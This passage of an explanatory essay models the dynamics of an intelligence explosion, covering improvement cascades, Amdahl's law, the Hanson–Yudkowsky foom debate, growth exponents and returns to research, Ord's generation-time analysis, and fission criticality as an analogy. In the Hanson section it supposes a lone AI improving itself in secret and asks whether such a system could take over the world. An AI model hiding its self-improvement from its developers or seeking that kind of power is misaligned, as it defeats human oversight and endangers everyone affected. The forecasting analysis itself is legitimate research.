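A simple model gives the expected length of a cascade. Suppose each improvement leads on average to *k* others that people would not otherwise have made. The first improvement leads to *k* more, those lead to *k*² more, and so on. Counting the first one, the expected total is

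1 + k + k² + k³ + ... = 1/(1 − k)

as long as *k* is below one. To see why, call the total *S*. After the first improvement there are on average *k* new chains, each with an expected length of *S*, so *S* = 1 + *kS*.

The expected number of improvements in a chain is two if *k* is 0.5, ten if it is 0.9, and a hundred if it is 0.99. Small changes in *k* matter much more when it is close to one. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.55 adds about a fifth of an improvement to the chain, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds ten. If *k* is one or more, the expected number is infinite. The same arithmetic applies to neutrons in a nuclear reactor.

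Individual chains vary widely around these averages. If the number of follow-ups to each improvement follows a Poisson distribution (the standard model for counts of independent events) with a mean of 0.9, about 41% of first improvements lead to no others. The average is still ten because a few chains are very long. One spectacular chain in the historical record is therefore compatible with a *k* below one, particularly if historians study it because it was spectacular.

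In practice, *k* is unlikely to stay constant. The table shows a hypothetical chain in which early improvements open the way to many others and later ones to only a few.

| Round | Expected improvements in the round | Follow-ups from each (*k*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0 |

The chain produces nine improvements and then stops. Someone who measured *k* over the first two rounds would find it well above one and might predict runaway growth. The third round produces the most improvements, but by then *k* has already fallen below one, so a high rate of progress doesn't guarantee that a cascade will continue.

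*k* can fall for several ordinary reasons. People use up the easy follow-ups, or two improvements lead to the same third one, which can only be made once. The next step may also need something from outside the chain, such as a material nobody can yet make.

### Combining what already exists

Each new component can combine with all the old ones, which may keep *k* from falling. With *n* components there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs. Ten components give 45 pairs and twenty give 190, so doubling the components roughly quadruples the pairs. The number of possible triples rises even faster, from 120 to 1,140.

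The biologist Stuart Kauffman calls the things that could arise next, given what exists now, the "adjacent possible". Existing technology makes the next thing possible but doesn't necessarily cause it. *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman, 2019) gives the Space Shuttle as an example. The Shuttle was out of reach before rocketry, but the paper includes it in the adjacent possible by the time Robert Goddard was trying to invent rockets in the early twentieth century.

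Their model describes a growing collection of items, such as tools:

new items per step = α₁ × (number of items) + α₂ × (number of pairs) + α₃ × (number of triples) + ...

Each α is the chance that a given item or combination produces something new in one step. The chance is smaller for larger combinations, which are harder to find and test. The paper's main example starts with ten items. At each step, a single item has a 1 in 100 chance of leading to a new one, a pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance, a triple 1 in a million, and so on.

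With these numbers, a collection of *n* items produces 1.01^*n* − 1 new ones per step. Ten items produce about one new item every ten steps, a hundred produce 1.7 per step, and a thousand produce about 21,000. Steel and colleagues calculate that the collection becomes infinitely large after about 242 steps on average. Their formula implies that growing from ten items to a hundred takes about 195 of those steps, and growing from a hundred to infinity takes only 47. The same rule therefore produces what looks like a long period of stagnation followed by an explosion.

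Items can also disappear, as harness shops did after the car arrived. The researchers ran ten simulations in which each item had a 1% chance of vanishing at every step. Seven collections exploded and three died out. At ten items, gains barely exceed losses, so luck can decide the outcome. Once a collection reached about a hundred items, it exploded very soon afterward. Hanson's threshold for culture could work similarly, with small groups losing skills about as fast as they invent them.

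The researchers also counted each item's descendants, all the later items that came from it directly or indirectly. Most items had few descendants, but a small number had very many. Such unevenness makes an average *k* unreliable.

The long slow start and sudden rise resemble the history of technology. Human ancestors had perhaps a dozen kinds of stone tool 2.6 million years ago. There were several hundred kinds by the late Ice Age and thousands in Mesopotamia about 5,000 years ago, and the paper puts today's number in the billions. The researchers claim only a qualitative fit. They acknowledge that outside changes such as mass production and international trade could also have sped up invention, though they think their model could include those too.

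The model's explosion depends on the assumption that every combination gets a chance to produce something at every step, however many combinations there are. The amount of testing therefore has to explode along with the number of items, which is impossible for a laboratory with a fixed staff. If it can test 45 pairs a month, it will need a month to test all the pairs of ten components and more than four months for twenty. With constant effort, a growing number of possibilities doesn't by itself produce a burst of discoveries. The laboratory will make discoveries faster only if a larger share of the pairs turn out to be useful, or if it gets better at choosing which ones to test.

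Cascades are also hard to forecast. *Biocosmology* (2022), a paper Kauffman co-wrote, argues that nobody can list in advance the possible next steps in the evolution of life. Yudkowsky likewise thought it very difficult to predict which improvements would cascade.

### Insights and last missing pieces

In a cascade, one solution leads to the next, while an insight makes a whole class of problems easier at once. An insight can look like a cascade because many improvements follow both. Suppose fifty problems would each take a year to solve, and a new branch of mathematics reduces this to a month. Researchers can then do fifty years of work in just over four, and they can take the problems in any order. If one proves impossible, the other 49 are no harder, whereas a single failure in a cascade can block every later step.

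*Cascades, Cycles, Insight* describes imaginary creatures that evolve the ability to add 5 to a number, and later to add 6 to odd numbers. Eventually they have enough special cases to handle almost everything in their environment, so they never evolve general addition. A person who understands addition can skip the special cases. Evolution has occasionally produced something similarly general, such as the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins. It could make a far wider range of proteins than cells were using when it evolved, so it made many later adaptations easier. Insights can also form cascades. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* gives the example of Newton's calculus, which is useful far beyond the theory of gravity.

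A last missing piece produces a jump for a different reason. The gain comes from the other parts, which were already there but could not work without it, so the piece can be trivial. In this respect the jump resembles the release of an overhang. One reader of Overcoming Bias gave the example of a system that lacks only oxygen. Oxygen is not a great design innovation, but the system fails without it and works perfectly when someone puts it back.

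Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the size of the gain. If a tool does a fraction *f* of a job *n* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

Making 95% of a job instantaneous speeds up the whole job at most twentyfold, because the remaining 5% still takes as long as before. Making 99% instantaneous speeds it up at most a hundredfold.

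| Share of the job the tool does | Tool 10 times faster | Tool 1,000 times faster | Instantaneous tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 91 times | 100 times |
| 100% | 10 times | 1,000 times | No limit |

If a tool already does 99% of a job, automating the last 1% makes the whole job eleven times faster when the tool is a thousand times as fast as a person, but only about 9% faster when it is ten times as fast. Automating the last part therefore causes a large jump only when the rest of the system is already extremely fast. Until the last part is automated, years of large improvements to the other parts may hardly affect the total time.

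In *AI-Foom Debate Summary*, Sotala applies the law to a whole research group. A group that writes better software still depends on others for chips and electricity, so its discoveries speed up only part of what it needs. This limits how far a cascade inside the group can go. Yudkowsky thought a runaway cascade would become more plausible as a group did more of its own production. Hanson replied that there is no general trend toward local production, because large specialized plants are often cheaper.

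AI may be missing pieces of this kind. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that a lack of long-term memory or continuous learning might be holding back systems that are otherwise very capable. It also says nobody knows how close today's systems are to any such threshold.

### A possible cascade in AI research

Recent AI development may include a cascade. Developers first trained language models to reason through problems at length before answering. Better reasoning made it practical to build coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct programs with little supervision. Coding agents might then make it easy to automate the experiments that AI researchers use to find further improvements.

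*Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) uses measurements by the research organisation METR to describe the rise in ability that such a chain would produce. METR estimates the length of the tasks that an AI system can complete about half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The figure was about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and 40 minutes for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in 2024. It reached about 6 hours with GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026.

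The figures are consistent with the idea that reasoning training led to coding agents, but they don't establish it. The task length grew about eightfold from 2022 to 2023, tenfold the next year and ninefold the year after. Growth didn't noticeably speed up when reasoning training arrived in 2024, though one figure per year is too coarse to rule out a short jump. Developers also used more compute and data over the same period. To show that one improvement made the next possible, researchers would need to compare similar models with and without reasoning training and see which were useful as coding agents.

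There is better evidence that coding agents help with AI research. Clark reports that AI developers use AI systems to write code, and increasingly to write tests and check the code. He concludes that this automates a major component of AI research and development and speeds up the people who do it. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells coding agents, but Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* agrees that they help. It says that coding assistants have made very difficult engineering problems in training larger models approachable, although it argues that this kind of self-improvement doesn't lead to a fast takeoff.

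The step from coding agents to new discoveries is the least certain. Agents can automate part of the work without finding improvements that would otherwise have stayed out of reach, and only such improvements extend a cascade. Amdahl's law also limits how much faster programming can speed up research. If programming takes half the time in a research project, even instantaneous programming makes the project only twice as fast. Most of the chain's potential therefore depends on automating the rest of the work, including choosing experiments, running them and interpreting the results.

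### Hanson's case for small innovations

Hanson's objection that innovation comes mostly in small pieces rests partly on economic research. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, he says that this research finds widely useful innovations to be less common, and that they usually need many small ones to support them. Intelligence covers almost every mental task, so he expects progress in it to come from a great many contributors.

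A programming language with many users improves faster than one with few, because each user benefits from the others' work. Similarly, a lone AI that improves itself in secret has to outpace a whole community that shares improvements. Hanson illustrated how much this would take with a series of twenty insights, each of which doubles a system's effectiveness and makes it just able to find the next. Sotala reports that Hanson accepted that the series would make a system about a million times more effective, but doubted that even this would let one AI take over the world. Hanson also saw no evidence that such a dense series of insights exists.

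After an early version of the Go program AlphaGo beat expectations, Hanson argued on Overcoming Bias that a small, secretive team can sometimes make a large advance in one product, but a nation combines the work of so many teams that no single advance changes its growth much. He thought an AI with human-level skill at most economically useful tasks would be more like a nation than a product. A reader added an example from the board game Arimaa, where a program had recently beaten the best human player. The program had gained about 400 rating points in a year, with a couple of changes worth 80 points each, a few worth 25 to 35, and many smaller ones.

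Yudkowsky replied by citing AlphaGo Zero, which Google's DeepMind announced in 2017. According to *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (Yudkowsky, 2017), the program passed the best human players after three days of playing against itself, without any of the knowledge of Go that people had accumulated over centuries. It used no human games and no hand-written knowledge, and its design was simpler than that of earlier versions, with one neural network instead of two. Yudkowsky also noted that computer Go had advanced from never seriously challenging professionals to far surpassing them in about two years, without any self-improvement of the kind he had predicted.

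AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that a simple design can replace a large amount of accumulated detail in one field. It is weaker evidence about general intelligence, because Go has fixed rules and a program can play millions of games against itself. Yudkowsky accepted that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo isn't a general AI. Hanson had already proposed a better test, compiling data on software projects to see whether some class of AI programs shows unusually large and general gains. Those data could be used to estimate how likely one small team is to pull far ahead.

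The two men also disagreed about how easily improvements spread. Yudkowsky pointed out that human ancestors pulled away from chimpanzees partly because their genetic improvements could not enter the chimpanzee gene pool. Knowledge passes between countries much more easily, which helps poorer economies catch up. He expected AI projects to share too little for rivals to keep up. But he admitted that open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared ideas, and he took Hanson's view more seriously as a result.

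Hanson's objection is stronger against a leap by one project than against cascades in general. One small improvement can also make others possible, and if developers share their improvements widely, each can lead to more in many laboratories. The whole field might then speed up abruptly without any one project getting far ahead.

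## Feedback cycles: output that becomes input

Two equations capture the difference between spending a bond's interest and reinvesting it. Spent interest adds up to *y* = *mt*, where *m* is the yearly interest and *t* the number of years. With reinvestment, the holding *y* grows in proportion to its own size:

dy/dt = my

Here dy/dt is the rate at which the holding grows and *m* is the interest rate. The solution is exponential growth, *y* = *y*₀e^(*mt*), where *y*₀ is the starting amount.

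*Sustained Strong Recursion* adds some less obvious cases. A man who earns $100,000 a year buys a bond that pays $500 a year. His cumulative earnings now rise by $100,500 a year, so they still grow linearly. Buying another $100 bond every year doesn't create a feedback cycle either, because the amount he invests doesn't depend on how much he earned. He does create one if he starts with $100,000 in bonds at 5% and always reinvests 80% of the interest. His holding then grows by 4% a year and exceeds $700,000 after fifty years.

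Yudkowsky tests for a feedback cycle by imagining that more of a process's output is added from outside and asking whether the process speeds up. He applied this test to the chip maker Intel, whose engineers use computers to design better ones. Computing power was doubling about every 18 months. He guessed that the next doubling would take 19 months if the engineers had only machines from 1998, and 17 if they received machines from 2018 in sealed boxes. Something other than computing power limited their work, so the feedback was weak. A commenter replied that nobody could simulate a modern chip on a 1998 computer, but Yudkowsky thought Intel could link many old machines at little cost.

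The answer changes if the engineers are themselves software running on Intel's chips, a scenario Yudkowsky offered as an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose each doubling takes 18 months of the engineers' own working time. After the first doubling they work twice as fast, so the second takes nine calendar months and the third four and a half. The total calendar time never exceeds 36 months, however many doublings follow. Giving these engineers chips from six doublings in the future would make them 64 times as fast.

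Hanson replied that growth factors can reinforce one another in a loop without making growth accelerate. He also thought the example left out the usual parts of even the simplest growth models. Yudkowsky accepted that a loop with weak returns would slow down, so they disagreed partly about how strong the returns are.

### The growth exponent

A standard way to express that strength is

dA/dt = cA^p

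where *A* is some measure of how good the AI is, *c* sets the overall speed, and *p* is the growth exponent. If *p* is 0, *A* grows along a straight line. If *p* is 1, it grows exponentially, like the reinvested bond. If *p* is more than 1, growth speeds up even in percentage terms.

The exponent also determines how long each doubling takes. Once *A* has doubled, the next doubling has to add twice as much, but *A* grows 2^*p* times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1−*p*) times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling takes 12 months.

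| Time taken, in months | *p* = 0.8 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second doubling | 13.8 | 12 | 10.4 |
| Third doubling | 15.8 | 12 | 9.1 |
| Fourth doubling | 18.2 | 12 | 7.9 |
| First ten doublings together | 242 | 120 | 70 |
| All later doublings included | No limit | No limit | 93 |

With *p* = 1.2, each doubling takes about 87% as long as the last, and the infinite series adds up to 12/(1 − 0.8706), or about 93 months. The first ten doublings take 70 months, the next ten take 17, and the ten after that take just over four. At 93 months the equation gives an infinite *A*, a point mathematicians call a singularity.

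In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity. The equation may still describe growth well for a while, just as an exponential curve describes the early growth of a population that later runs out of food.

Extrapolating too far is an old mistake. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in 1960, three researchers fitted a curve of this kind, with *p* = 2, to two thousand years of world population. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, but population growth has slowed since the 1960s.

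In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that an AI working on itself should either run out of improvements quickly or enter runaway growth. He thought steady, moderate growth was unlikely because it would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. A reader objected that in dy/dt = my, *m* can take any value, so there is no boundary between fast and slow growth.

Yudkowsky is right about the shape of the curve, which depends on *p*, since an exponent of exactly 1 would be a coincidence. But the reader's objection is about speed, and it is also right, because speed depends on *c* and a process with *p* above 1 can take centuries to become noticeable if *c* is small enough.

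Over a short period, it also matters little whether *p* is slightly above or slightly below 1. If the first doubling takes 12 months, ten doublings take 113 months with *p* = 1.02 and 128 months with *p* = 0.98. The first process reaches infinity, but only after 73 years, and the second never does. Growth doesn't quickly die out when *p* is below 1, either. With *p* = 0.8, *A* eventually grows in proportion to the fifth power of time.

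Yudkowsky also argued that people could manage only a narrow part of the range of possible speeds, so a self-improving AI would probably be far too slow to matter or far too fast to follow. Another reader replied that the speed wouldn't be picked at random from that range. People would do all of the early work on such an AI, and it would depend on the human economy for parts and power for some time afterwards, so its progress would at least begin at a human pace.

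### Where the exponent comes from

Economists have a model of research that gives *p* a meaning. It dates from a 1995 paper by Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

*A* is the level of technology, *L* is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort and plays the same role as the exponent *a* in the formula for resource overhangs. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and the amount of research labour stays fixed, technology's percentage growth rate halves every time technology doubles.

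With a fixed number of human researchers, the growth exponent is 1 − β, which is less than 1, so growth slows in percentage terms. Jones attributed the steady growth of modern economies to the growing number of researchers.

Automation changes the result because better technology then supplies more labour. Suppose AI systems do all the research, *C* is the compute they run on, and *A* is how efficiently they use it. The amount of labour is *L* = *CA*, since doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

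dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If compute stays constant, this is the growth equation with *p* = 1 + λ − β. The percentage growth rate rises when λ is larger than β, that is, when the extra labour more than offsets the increasing difficulty of the work.

Many writers describe the same threshold with the ratio *r* = λ/β, called the returns to research, which is the number of times output doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. To keep technology growing at a steady rate, the gain from extra labour (L^λ) must match the growing difficulty (A^β), so each doubling of labour supports λ/β doublings of technology. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that *p* is above 1 exactly when *r* is above 1. But the two numbers usually differ, because *p* = 1 + β(*r* − 1).

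| λ | β | *p* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 3 |

The last two rows have the same growth exponent, although one has twice the returns to research of the other. The numbers can also coincide. Li and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 as an illustration, which gives a *p* of 1.39 and an *r* of 1.386, because the two measures agree when β is 1. (A λ above 1 means that doubling the labour more than doubles the pace, whereas Jones assumed that duplication would keep it at 1 or below.)

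Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate the threshold with a toy model in which a fixed set of chips runs one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. After two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second doubling takes only three papers and each later one takes half as many again as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and the total stays under eight months however many doublings follow. Research gets harder in both cases, but the number of researchers doubles each time, so progress speeds up if the number of papers needed for each doubling grows less than twofold and slows if it grows more than twofold.

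If the number of papers exactly doubled, growth would be exponential. Yudkowsky dismissed a similar coincidence as unlikely, but Eth and Davidson suggest that people might bring this one about. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments tightened their rules when infections rose and relaxed them when infections fell. They might similarly hold AI research back when it seemed too fast and encourage it when too slow.

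Progress with an *r* below 1 can still be very fast for a time, even though each doubling takes longer than the last. In an example with an *r* of 0.7, AI software takes a month to become twice as good, and the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. The software becomes about thirty times better in less than a year.

Readers have to check what an author means by *r*, because Ord uses it for the growth exponent, which is *p* here, while Eth and Davidson use it for λ/β, the returns to research. With returns to research of 3 and no duplicated effort, each doubling takes 63% as long as the one before. With a growth exponent of 3, each takes only 25% as long. Someone who confused the two would correctly judge whether growth accelerates but badly misjudge how fast.

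The step *L* = *CA* is also open to objection because it treats an improvement in AI as equivalent to having more researchers of the same quality. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that on this assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper instead uses two channels of feedback. Better capability increases the share of research tasks that AI can do, and better efficiency increases the amount of work a given stock of chips does on those tasks.

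Ord similarly says that the usual model describes an explosion of efficiency or labour, not of intelligence. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also choose to make their successors smarter. In 2008, Yudkowsky said that his own example, in which researchers only become faster, avoids the difficult part of the problem.

### Three loops with different delays

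The growth equation has a single *A*, but Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three ways AI can feed back into its own development. In the software loop, AI systems improve training algorithms, data and the software around a model. In the chip technology loop, they do the research of companies such as Nvidia (which designs chips), TSMC (which makes them) and ASML (which builds TSMC's machines). The same number of factories then produces better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run more factories, and mine and transport the raw materials.

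| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | About 50% | 10^12 times |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make new chips | About 65% | 10^6 times |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | About 80% | 10^5 times with energy available on Earth |

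Effective compute combines the amount of computation with how efficiently the software uses it. The probabilities are rough judgements that leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. They depend partly on estimates of returns to research, and the software figure is especially uncertain because a fixed supply of chips would limit experiments.

The feedback loops that seem most likely to accelerate also have the slowest cycles. Robots that can build every part of a factory can double their output by doubling their number, as long as there are enough raw materials, and any improvement in the robots would make growth faster than exponential. But each cycle requires construction, which takes years. Improving software requires only a training run, and some changes to a finished model take days, but there is less reason to expect returns to stay high.

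Forethought expects AI to take over the software work first, because it is entirely digital and AI companies have their own employees' work to learn from. Chip researchers pass much of their knowledge from person to person and have to test their ideas on physical equipment. Chip production also needs advanced robots, and robotics has advanced slowly relative to other parts of AI.

Feedback loops that are each too weak to sustain accelerating growth can sustain it together. Suppose AI researchers do all the work on both software and chips, with an *r* of 0.7 for software and 0.5 for chips. When their total effort doubles, software improves by 0.7 of a doubling and chips by 0.5. The amount of AI labour depends on the product of the two, so it grows by 1.2 doublings, which is more than the one doubling of effort.

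In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find the same effect in a larger model of the economy. Advances in one field of research help research in others, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh diminishing returns. In one simple simulation, complete automation of software research and 5% automation in other fields led to a singularity within six years. Even with bottlenecks, the model's growth became explosive if automation advanced fast enough.

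Feedback loops with different delays may not produce smooth growth. In one scenario that Forethought considers fairly plausible, a burst of software progress multiplies effective compute about a thousandfold and then slows. Growth resumes later, slowly at first, when AI begins to improve chips and build factories. In another scenario, the software burst is so large that the new systems find ways to build factories much faster, and the later loops start before any slowdown is visible.

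### Why generation time matters

The growth equation assumes that every improvement starts to help immediately, but real feedback happens in steps. Ord gives the example of a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker. Sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the howl gets louder in steps of that length. The steps in AI development are far longer, because a new model can't help build its successor until its developers have finished training it. The generation time is the time it takes to go round the cycle once.

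With a fixed generation time, growth can't reach infinity by any date, however strong the feedback is, because the cycle will have completed only a finite number of rounds, each adding a finite amount. Suppose each round adds the square of the current level. Starting from 2, the level goes to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, with the number of digits roughly doubling each time. The same rule (*p* = 2) does give a singularity in the continuous equation.

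Ord's theorem states what a stepwise process needs in order to reach infinity in a finite time. First, the generation times of all the rounds, taken together, have to add up to a finite total. Second, *A* has to keep growing without any upper limit. If the first round takes half a year and each later one takes half as long as the last, the total is

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1

so the process completes infinitely many rounds within a year. Adding just one unit to *A* in each round is then enough for a singularity. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but too slowly, because their sum has no limit.

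Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. If the generation times shrink as 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of the round, and each round multiplies *A* by 2^*A*, then *A* grows extremely fast but remains finite at every date. If the times shrink slightly faster, as 1/*n*^1.01, there is a singularity even if round *n* adds only 1/*n* to *A*.

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a process that meets both conditions. He supposed that AIs do the research that makes computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year because the AIs now run twice as fast, and the one after that takes six months. The whole series of doublings takes four years. The same arithmetic applies to Yudkowsky's engineers, who run on their own chips.

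Doubling time is an unreliable substitute for generation time. If a cycle's generation time is fixed but each round multiplies *A* by a larger number than the last, the doubling time can shrink towards zero without leading to a singularity.

Growth can therefore be faster than exponential without leading to a singularity. In the continuous equation, this happens only in special cases, such as dA/dt = A log A, which might apply if each researcher became slightly more productive as the research population grew. When the steps have a minimum length, strong feedback normally produces this kind of growth.

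Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with different mathematics. In their models, any fixed delay between making an improvement and using it, however short, prevents a singularity. If *r* is above 1, the total number of doublings eventually grows by a factor of about *r* during each delay. With their illustrative *r* of 1.386, a system that had doubled ten times would reach about 14 doublings after one more delay and 19 after two. If the delay were a three-month training run, the system would improve roughly 600-fold in six months, so growth could be too fast for anyone to keep up with even without a singularity.

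The same paper also considers improvements that arrive at random, without a delay, at a rate that rises with *A*. In this model a singularity is still certain if *r* is above 1 and impossible otherwise, but its date is uncertain. Even for a forecaster who knows the model exactly, that uncertainty stays the same fraction of the remaining time as the event gets closer. If it is half of the remaining time two years ahead, it will still be half of the remaining time two weeks ahead.

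Generation times depend partly on engineering. Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms could shorten training as well as improve the result. If training became thirty times more efficient, a developer could cut each run to a third of its length and use the remaining tenfold gain for a larger model. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion in software without preventing it. Ord thinks training times would eventually reach a minimum. Some feedback is very quick, as when a model rewrites the software around it in seconds, but repeated rewrites would soon stop helping if the model itself stayed the same. Better training methods take months to produce gains, and a successor to the current generation of chip-making machines takes decades.

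### From human speed to saturation

A minimum generation time would turn runaway growth into very fast but steady exponential growth. Suppose each round makes AI systems 50% better. With one round every six months, they become 2.25 times as good each year. If automation shortens the rounds to one month and no further, growth accelerates until the systems become about 130 times as good each year, then continues at that rate.

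Ord considers this pattern quite plausible and divides it into four phases:

1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum, and AI improves exponentially at machine speed.
4. Improvements become harder to find, and progress levels off.

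The whole curve of progress looks like a stretched S, and it might level off far below any ultimate limit of intelligence. The best possible neural network may be much worse than some other design running on the same hardware, or the training data may lack information that cleverness can't replace. The first AI in the series might also have flaws that stop its successors from getting much better.

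A forecaster who measured *p* during the second phase would find it above 1 and might predict a singularity, although the acceleration would end as soon as the rounds stopped getting shorter. More generally, whether growth reaches infinity depends on how the process behaves at every future level of *A*, so no measurement over a limited range can settle it. For example, if monthly growth went from 10% to 20% to 30% and kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, it would accelerate forever without a singularity, even though the first few months look explosive. Ord still counts a measured exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as some evidence against it. Choosing the right measure of intelligence is a separate difficulty.

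He also warns that progress could be dangerously fast even without a singularity. If automation made AI research ten times as fast and changed nothing else about the curve, a decade of progress would happen every year. That would meet the definition of an abrupt gain even without further acceleration. He therefore suggests that governments might require leading developers to report their current generation times, particularly for the main stages of training.

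## The fission chain reaction and criticality

A nuclear chain reaction is a feedback cycle in which physicists can measure both the multiplication factor and the generation time. It depends on fission, the splitting of an atomic nucleus. When a neutron (an uncharged particle found in most nuclei) hits a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus may split into two smaller ones. The split releases energy and an average of 2.42 neutrons, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory* (1993), a training handbook for reactor staff. Each of these neutrons may split another nucleus.

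Suppose 100 nuclei split and release 242 neutrons. If exactly 100 of those neutrons split another nucleus, the multiplication factor *k* is 1 and the reaction just sustains itself, even though the other 142 neutrons cause no fission. If 101 do, *k* is 1.01. The University of Idaho's *Neutron multiplication factor* defines a reactor as subcritical when *k* is below 1, critical when it equals 1 and supercritical when it is above 1.

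### What raises and lowers *k*

Some neutrons leak out through the reactor's surface, and its structure and impurities absorb others. Most natural uranium is uranium-238, which absorbs many neutrons without splitting. Uranium-235 also absorbs some neutrons without splitting, so it releases only 2.07 new neutrons for each slow neutron it absorbs.

A larger reactor loses a smaller share of its neutrons because fission releases them throughout its volume, but they escape only through its surface. Doubling a sphere's width multiplies its surface area by four and its volume by eight.

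Most reactors also need a moderator, a material such as graphite or water that slows neutrons down. Fission releases fast neutrons, but slow ones are far more likely to split uranium-235. Uranium-238 captures neutrons most readily at certain intermediate speeds. Designers put the uranium in separate lumps so that neutrons slow down in the moderator, away from the uranium-238.

Operators adjust *k* with control rods, which contain a strong neutron absorber such as cadmium. Pushing a rod in lowers *k*, and pulling it out raises *k*. In many reactors, *k* also falls as the fuel warms up, because uranium-238 captures more neutrons. This helps to limit a rise in power.

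The margin by which *k* exceeds 1 can be very small. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) describes the first reactor, Chicago Pile-1, which Fermi's team built from uranium and graphite in 1942. Beforehand, his colleagues tested samples of the materials to find what *k* would be in an infinitely large pile, which would leak no neutrons. Uranium oxide gave 1.032 in one brand of graphite and 1.039 in a purer one, while uranium metal in the purer graphite gave about 1.07. The team had only about six tons of the metal, so most of the pile contained oxide. The finished pile leaked about 5% of its neutrons, which left *k* barely above 1.

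### Subcritical multiplication

A subcritical reactor still contains neutrons, because some uranium nuclei split spontaneously. In the handbook's example, this source adds *S* = 100 neutrons in every generation, and *k* is 0.6. The first 100 neutrons produce 60 in the next generation, and the source adds another 100, making 160. The next three generations contain 196, 218 and 231 neutrons, and the number eventually settles at 250.

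At that level, the reactor loses as many neutrons in each generation as the source adds. The sum is the same as for the expected length of a cascade:

settled level = S/(1 − k)

The table shows how sharply the level rises as *k* approaches 1, and how many generations a reactor that starts with no neutrons needs to get within 1% of its settled level.

| *k* | Settled level | Generations to get within 1% |
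|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.5 × *S* | 9 |
| 0.9 | 10 × *S* | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 × *S* | About 460 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 × *S* | About 4,600 |

If *k* is exactly 1, nothing offsets the source, so the level rises by *S* every generation. If *k* is above 1, the level grows exponentially unless something lowers *k*.

A reactor just below the critical point can look much like one just above it, because the neutron count climbs for a long time in both. To tell them apart, operators have to wait to see whether the count levels off.

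### Predicting the critical point

Operators can predict the critical point without crossing it. The count rate is proportional to 1/(1 − *k*), so its inverse falls to zero at the critical point. Operators plot the inverse after each small change and extend the line to zero. They don't need to know the strength of the source, because they compare each count with the first one.

The U.S. Department of Energy handbook gives an example in which operators withdraw a control rod two inches at a time.

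| Rod withdrawn (inches) | Counts per second | First count ÷ current count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1 |
| 4 | 67 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 120 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 192 | 0.26 |
| 12 | 500 | 0.10 |

The counts rise faster and faster, and it is hard to tell from them where the reactor will become critical. Their inverse falls in nearly a straight line that reaches zero at about 13 inches.

Fermi's team used a version of this method while building the pile. Every night they left a piece of indium foil near the centre, and the next morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. The reading would have risen with the square of the pile's radius even if the materials had given a *k* of only 1 before leakage. Fermi therefore divided the square of the radius by the reading, instead of simply taking the inverse of the reading.

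| Layers built | Foil reading (counts per minute) | Radius squared ÷ reading |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 29 | 221 | 229 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |

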